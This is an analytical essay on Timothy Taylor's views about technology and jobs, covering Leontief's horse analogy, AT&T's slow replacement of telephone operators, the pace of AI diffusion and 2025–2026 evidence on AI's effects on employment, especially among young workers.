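In his 2024 post on Conversable Economist, Taylor gives what he calls a conventional message for economists, that labour markets suffer disruption, sometimes severe, and the ultimate answer is growth in other kinds of employment. He sees a case for unemployment insurance and training during the transition. This is a fair summary for the city as a whole, but "transition" understates a disruption that still affected people a decade later.

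### Taylor's remedies

Taylor gave his fullest account of what governments should do in an August 2016 post on Conversable Economist, in response to Wassily Leontief. He agrees with Leontief that policy should not obstruct new technology, even indirectly. Leontief wanted employers, unions and government to plan the adjustment together, but Taylor doubts that this would work in American politics. Letting technology advance means accepting strong disruption to existing businesses, and Leontief's plan would give those businesses and their workers a large say.

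Taylor thinks Leontief made the earlier adjustment sound too easy. Leontief had described an Iowa farm family who bought machinery, worked shorter hours and lived better. Taylor points out that about 90% of the family's neighbours from fifty years earlier had left farming.

Taylor would rather deal with inequality directly. He suggests higher taxes on people with high incomes, subsidies that raise the pay of low-income workers, and more public spending on schools, retraining, help finding jobs, public transport, safety, parks and libraries. His list is more modest than the 1966 commission's, which included public service jobs and a minimum family income.

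These measures would help people with low incomes, whatever the cause, so they would do little for some displaced workers. A wage subsidy might have helped a former operator who became a waitress, but it would have done nothing for one who never worked again and little for a skilled worker whose wage fell from good to average. Training is probably most useful to the young, but in the operators' case the young adjusted fairly well without it.

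In his 2020 post on Conversable Economist, Taylor looks back at the remedies discussed in 1940, which included unemployment insurance, pensions, public works and payments to dismissed workers. He thinks the country has since got better at cushioning the costs of new technology and spreading its benefits, but that "no plausible safety net will eliminate the trauma". He accepts this because technological change also brings higher wages, new products and a better standard of living.

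## Whether AI makes this time different

In September 1982, with American unemployment above 10%, Wassily Leontief wrote in *Scientific American* that past experience was no longer a reliable guide to technological change. Earlier machines had replaced human muscle, but computers were starting to replace the human nervous system, taking over simple and then "increasingly complex" mental tasks from office workers. Leontief therefore doubted that labour would remain the main ingredient of production. Taylor discussed the essay in his August 2016 post on Conversable Economist and found it very similar to what some writers were saying at the time.

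### Leontief's horses

In a newsletter the following April, Leontief returned to the comparison with horses he had used against the 1966 commission. He added that lower pay would not have kept the horses in work, because a farmer could not put off buying a tractor by "feeding them less oats". Leontief expected human labour to become less important in the same way, even in services such as banking. He noted that getting rid of the horses had caused no political trouble because "horses don't vote".

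The point about oats is a good reply to the argument from comparative advantage, which says that people will always have something useful to do. A horse's wage is its feed. Once a tractor could do the horse's work for less than the price of the oats, the horse could have competed only on too little feed to survive. People would be in the same position if machines could do all human work for less than it costs a person to live.

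That has not happened so far. Semafor's *How AI is changing radiology* (2025) points out that farm workers found other work when machinery arrived, while cars replaced horses. Engines came to pull and carry better than horses did, but farm workers could learn jobs that no machine could do. It is hard to know whether AI will leave enough jobs like that.

Taylor thinks Leontief overstated the case by calling it "a simple fact" that the economy would need fewer people. Leontief had feared that each business cycle was leaving unemployment higher than the last, but unemployment fell to 5.5% or lower in several later periods, including much of the time from February 2015 until Taylor wrote. In Taylor's view, income inequality did rise steadily, while opportunities for low-skilled workers shrank.

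The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to deliberate policy decisions that weakened workers' bargaining position, rather than to technology. If that is right, Leontief correctly predicted inequality but was wrong about its main cause.

Taylor also doubts that computers are more disruptive than earlier machines. Farming employed about 25–30% of American workers fifty years before Leontief's essay and only 2–3% when it appeared. The decline averaged roughly half a percentage point of the workforce a year. Over two generations, many families could leave farming simply because the children took other jobs. A change of the same size in ten years would be much harder on people.

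### What Taylor concedes

Taylor has never claimed that history settles whether AI makes this time different. In a 2014 post on Conversable Economist, he wrote that nobody can prove that something in the future "either will or will not be completely different" from what came before. But he was "highly wary" of such claims, because people have often thought their own time unique, and their claims looked less convincing a few years later. In a March 2016 post on the same blog, he added a caution for people who agree with him, an "obligatory reminder" that the fact that past fears did not come true does not prove that current ones won't.

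Two centuries of evidence include few technologies that changed the whole economy. A generous count might include four: steam, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. By a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has happened in all of *n* trials, the chance that it fails to happen in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2), or 1 in 6 after four trials. This shows that a perfect record over two hundred years is compatible with a substantial risk. It is no good as a forecast, though, because the rule assumes that AI is one more trial of the same kind, which is what people disagree about. Taylor could add many more cases of single occupations, such as blacksmiths, but an occupation can disappear without testing whether a whole economy will run out of work.

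People who think AI is different also have a poor record, though a much shorter one. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, said that universities should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%, according to an economist quoted by Fortune (2026), and the country has a shortage of them. Hinton has clarified that his prediction was only about analysing images. Failed predictions like this make Taylor wary, but the number of radiologists could still fall, as the number of bank tellers did after growing for years.

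Taylor made his most specific concession in a May 2019 post on Conversable Economist, taking it from Atack and colleagues. A factory worker in the 1890s needed to master only one or two tasks, and for much of the twentieth century specialising led to a fairly secure, well-paid job. Atack and colleagues suggest that when no single job is safe, people may do better with "a suite of diverse, relatively uncorrelated skills", and that in this sense this time may really be different. Taylor saw a lot of truth in this as he watched his own children's generation grow up. He thought many people were "still mentally in the 1890s", looking for the one skill that would guarantee a good job.

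Like the advice to spread savings across several investments, this advice protects people only if their skills don't all lose value together. A single AI model can now do accounting, translation and programming to some degree, so someone who learns all three would be better protected by adding plumbing. The advice was easier to follow in 2019, when a program that could translate could not also do the accounts.

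### How quickly AI could spread

Taylor doesn't expect a sudden upheaval, mainly because new technologies spread slowly through firms and households. In his 2024 post on Conversable Economist, he draws on a second paper by Feigenbaum and Gross, about why AT&T took so long to replace its telephone operators. Mechanical switching dates from the 1880s. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and didn't finish phasing out the operators until 1978.

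AT&T had good reasons to replace its operators quickly. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the country, and operators made up over half its workforce. Its records show that it knew the limits of manual switching as early as the 1900s. But it had built its equipment, prices, accounting and billing around operators, so replacing them meant changing all of those too. Taylor wonders whether AT&T would have moved faster if it had not been a monopoly. He concludes more broadly that big innovations require a lot of reorganisation, and that even if AI proves to be a wonderful invention, it will take "years and decades" to spread through the economy.

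AI has several advantages over the dial telephone. It runs on computers that most offices already own, and the firms that might use it usually have competitors. It is also improving as it spreads. Misra, quoted in Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI*, says that people went from talking to AI in January 2025 to having it carry out work for them in early 2026. A tool that helps an employee may therefore replace that employee a year later.

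A better tool doesn't necessarily replace the person who uses it, though. In a March 2026 post on Conversable Economist, Taylor quotes Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, who argue that a tool must be nearly flawless to work alone but can make mistakes and still be useful to an expert. They therefore expect AI to be better at collaborating with people than at replacing them. This argument is sensible while AI is unreliable, but it becomes less reassuring as AI improves.

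Firms are also using much less AI than they could. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow", mostly through subscriptions. The executives expected AI to reduce total employment slightly in the near term. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found that people were using AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could theoretically do. So AI's rapid improvement doesn't refute Taylor's claim about diffusion, but it is building up a large amount of unused capability that firms could adopt quickly once they work out how.

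The economist Guy Berger makes a better version of Taylor's claim in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026). Like Taylor, he expects the overall change to take "years and probably decades", but he expects it to come as a long, staggered series of transitions, some of them rapid. AT&T fits this description well. The company took about sixty years to replace its operators nationally, but the young women in each city lost most of their operating jobs as soon as that city switched. A country can therefore have time to adjust to a slow change while the people in a particular job may have little.

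### Taylor's posts on AI in 2026

Taylor returned to AI several times in 2026 and was cautious about the evidence. In February, he called it "pretty thin" in *Some evidence on AI productivity and labor markets* (Conversable Economist, 2026). He summarised a review by Eric Fruits and Kristian Stout, who emphasise that most forecasts follow from their assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect, how fast it will spread and whether it will help workers or replace them. "Choose your assumptions, and you can choose your outcome," he wrote. Studies of particular workplaces found substantial gains, often largest for the least skilled workers, but researchers had tended to pick jobs where they expected gains. Taylor did not think anyone had a clear sense of what AI tools would be in five or ten years.

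By August he was more definite about economic growth. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he endorses an argument by the economist Charles Jones. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, including during the spread of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Computing power has grown about 100 million times since the early 1970s without making people 100 million times more productive. Jones explains this through "weak links". The part of a process that is hardest to improve limits the whole process, as a faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so making it free would have a limited effect. In one illustrative calculation, AI replaces all mental labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by 19%.

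Someone can be unsure what AI will be in ten years and still be fairly confident about its effect on growth over twenty, because Jones's limits come from everything AI doesn't improve, such as land, energy and slow-moving organisations. Most economists in a recent survey also thought growth would rise only a little, according to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. If AI improved rapidly, which they considered unlikely but plausible, they expected much faster growth, more inequality and the loss of millions of jobs.

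Modest growth isn't necessarily good news for workers, though. If AI replaced all mental labour and output rose by only 19%, the displacement effect would be very large and the productivity effect small, as with a so-so technology. Pay would depend on the weak links. Wages should rise for tasks that only people could do if those were the weak links, but if land and energy were, most of the gains would go to their owners. Taylor's post is about growth and doesn't cover the effect on pay.

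### If AI can do the new tasks too

In the past, technology created new tasks, and people did them because machines could not. A general AI might learn new tasks as quickly as they appeared. The reinstatement effect would then create new tasks without creating jobs for people. Leontief made the same argument about earlier, less capable computers.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026), who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of thirty-five did. AI could replace work done by staff ranging from recent graduates to seasoned academics. Furman does not claim certainty, and his estimate is about reproducing the council's past work, which is easier than deciding what it should do next. But junior staff learn the job by doing that work, so an office that stopped hiring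 them could eventually run short of experienced people.

The economist Noah Smith replies on Noahpinion that AI is probably creating as many new tasks for people as it is replacing, or slightly more. In one survey he cites, 11% of respondents said AI had introduced a task that nobody had been doing. He admits that this evidence is about companies, not jobs. It also comes from the AI of 2026, which still needs a good deal of human help, while the objection is about what will happen when AI needs much less. For now, the objection is a reason to be uncertain about the future, and present employment figures cannot remove that uncertainty.

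### The employment evidence so far

Taylor's claim that technology does not reduce total employment has held up so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment.

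Other studies compare occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs* (EIG, 2025) reached similar results with five measures of exposure. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* reports that they found unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to official records. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* calls the effect they found on earnings and hours "a precise and stubborn zero".

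These results count against the idea that mass technological unemployment has already begun. They are weaker evidence about what will happen when firms use AI more heavily. Unemployment by occupation is also a poor way to detect trouble among young people, because statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job and many new graduates have never had a job.

The evidence on young people is more worrying. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. This gap had widened steadily over the previous year. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of the young workers fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% among the others, so the 19% is the difference relative to their peers (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81), not the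 share of jobs that disappeared.

An earlier version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), gives two reasons to suspect AI. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, but grew where they mostly used it as an aid. The decline also remained after the researchers accounted for changes affecting whole firms, so it did not occur only because struggling companies had more workers in exposed jobs.

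Iscenko and Millet (2026) offer another explanation. If an occupation hires nobody of any age for a year and dismisses nobody, about a quarter of its workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 and aren't replaced, so that group shrinks while the older groups stay level. Because hiring slowed most in occupations exposed to AI, this effect could look like AI replacing the young. This is a serious criticism of the claim that AI replaces young workers in particular. But it doesn't explain why hiring slowed most in those occupations, and AI could be part of the reason.

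The Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, found a smaller decline in household survey data. The employment share of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. People aged 20 to 24 are only about 9% of the labour force, so this could add at most about 0.1 percentage points to national unemployment (0.9 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08). The Dallas Fed also found no increase in layoffs among these young workers. They can therefore face a real problem even if Taylor's claim about total employment is right.

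Young people have also had trouble finding work outside the exposed occupations. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years among both young graduates and young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs.

A weak market for beginners probably explains a good part of this. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* concludes that the business cycle matters most, but demand for AI skills accounts for a meaningful share of the recent decline. It argues that this demand raises the requirements for entry-level jobs, so AI can shut beginners out even where it isn't doing their work.

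Entry-level headcount at the firms that invested most in AI grew by 12% in the two years after adoption, according to a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs, reported in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026). This fits Taylor's view that technology can make workers more valuable. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because growing firms can afford more of both AI and people, and they may be taking business from competitors that are hiring less.

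In Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026), Taylor thinks students' fears are exaggerated but the change is real. Unemployment among recent graduates was a little over 5%, which he does not consider a "job apocalypse", but it used to be lower than the national rate and is now higher. He suggests three possible causes, each of which may play some part: AI, the difficulty of supervising beginners who work from home, and schooling disrupted by the pandemic. Disrupted schooling does not easily explain why young people did worse in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but remote work might, since many of the most exposed jobs are desk jobs that people can do from home.

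If AI is responsible, it is hurting a different group of workers than AT&T's introduction of the dial telephone did. Experienced operators suffered most then, and the young women who came after them found other work. In 2026, experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs while beginners struggle to get one. The payroll gap does not show how many of those beginners found work in other occupations. Taylor recommends unemployment insurance during a transition, but in the United States it generally pays only people who have already held a job, so it would do little for beginners who have not found work.
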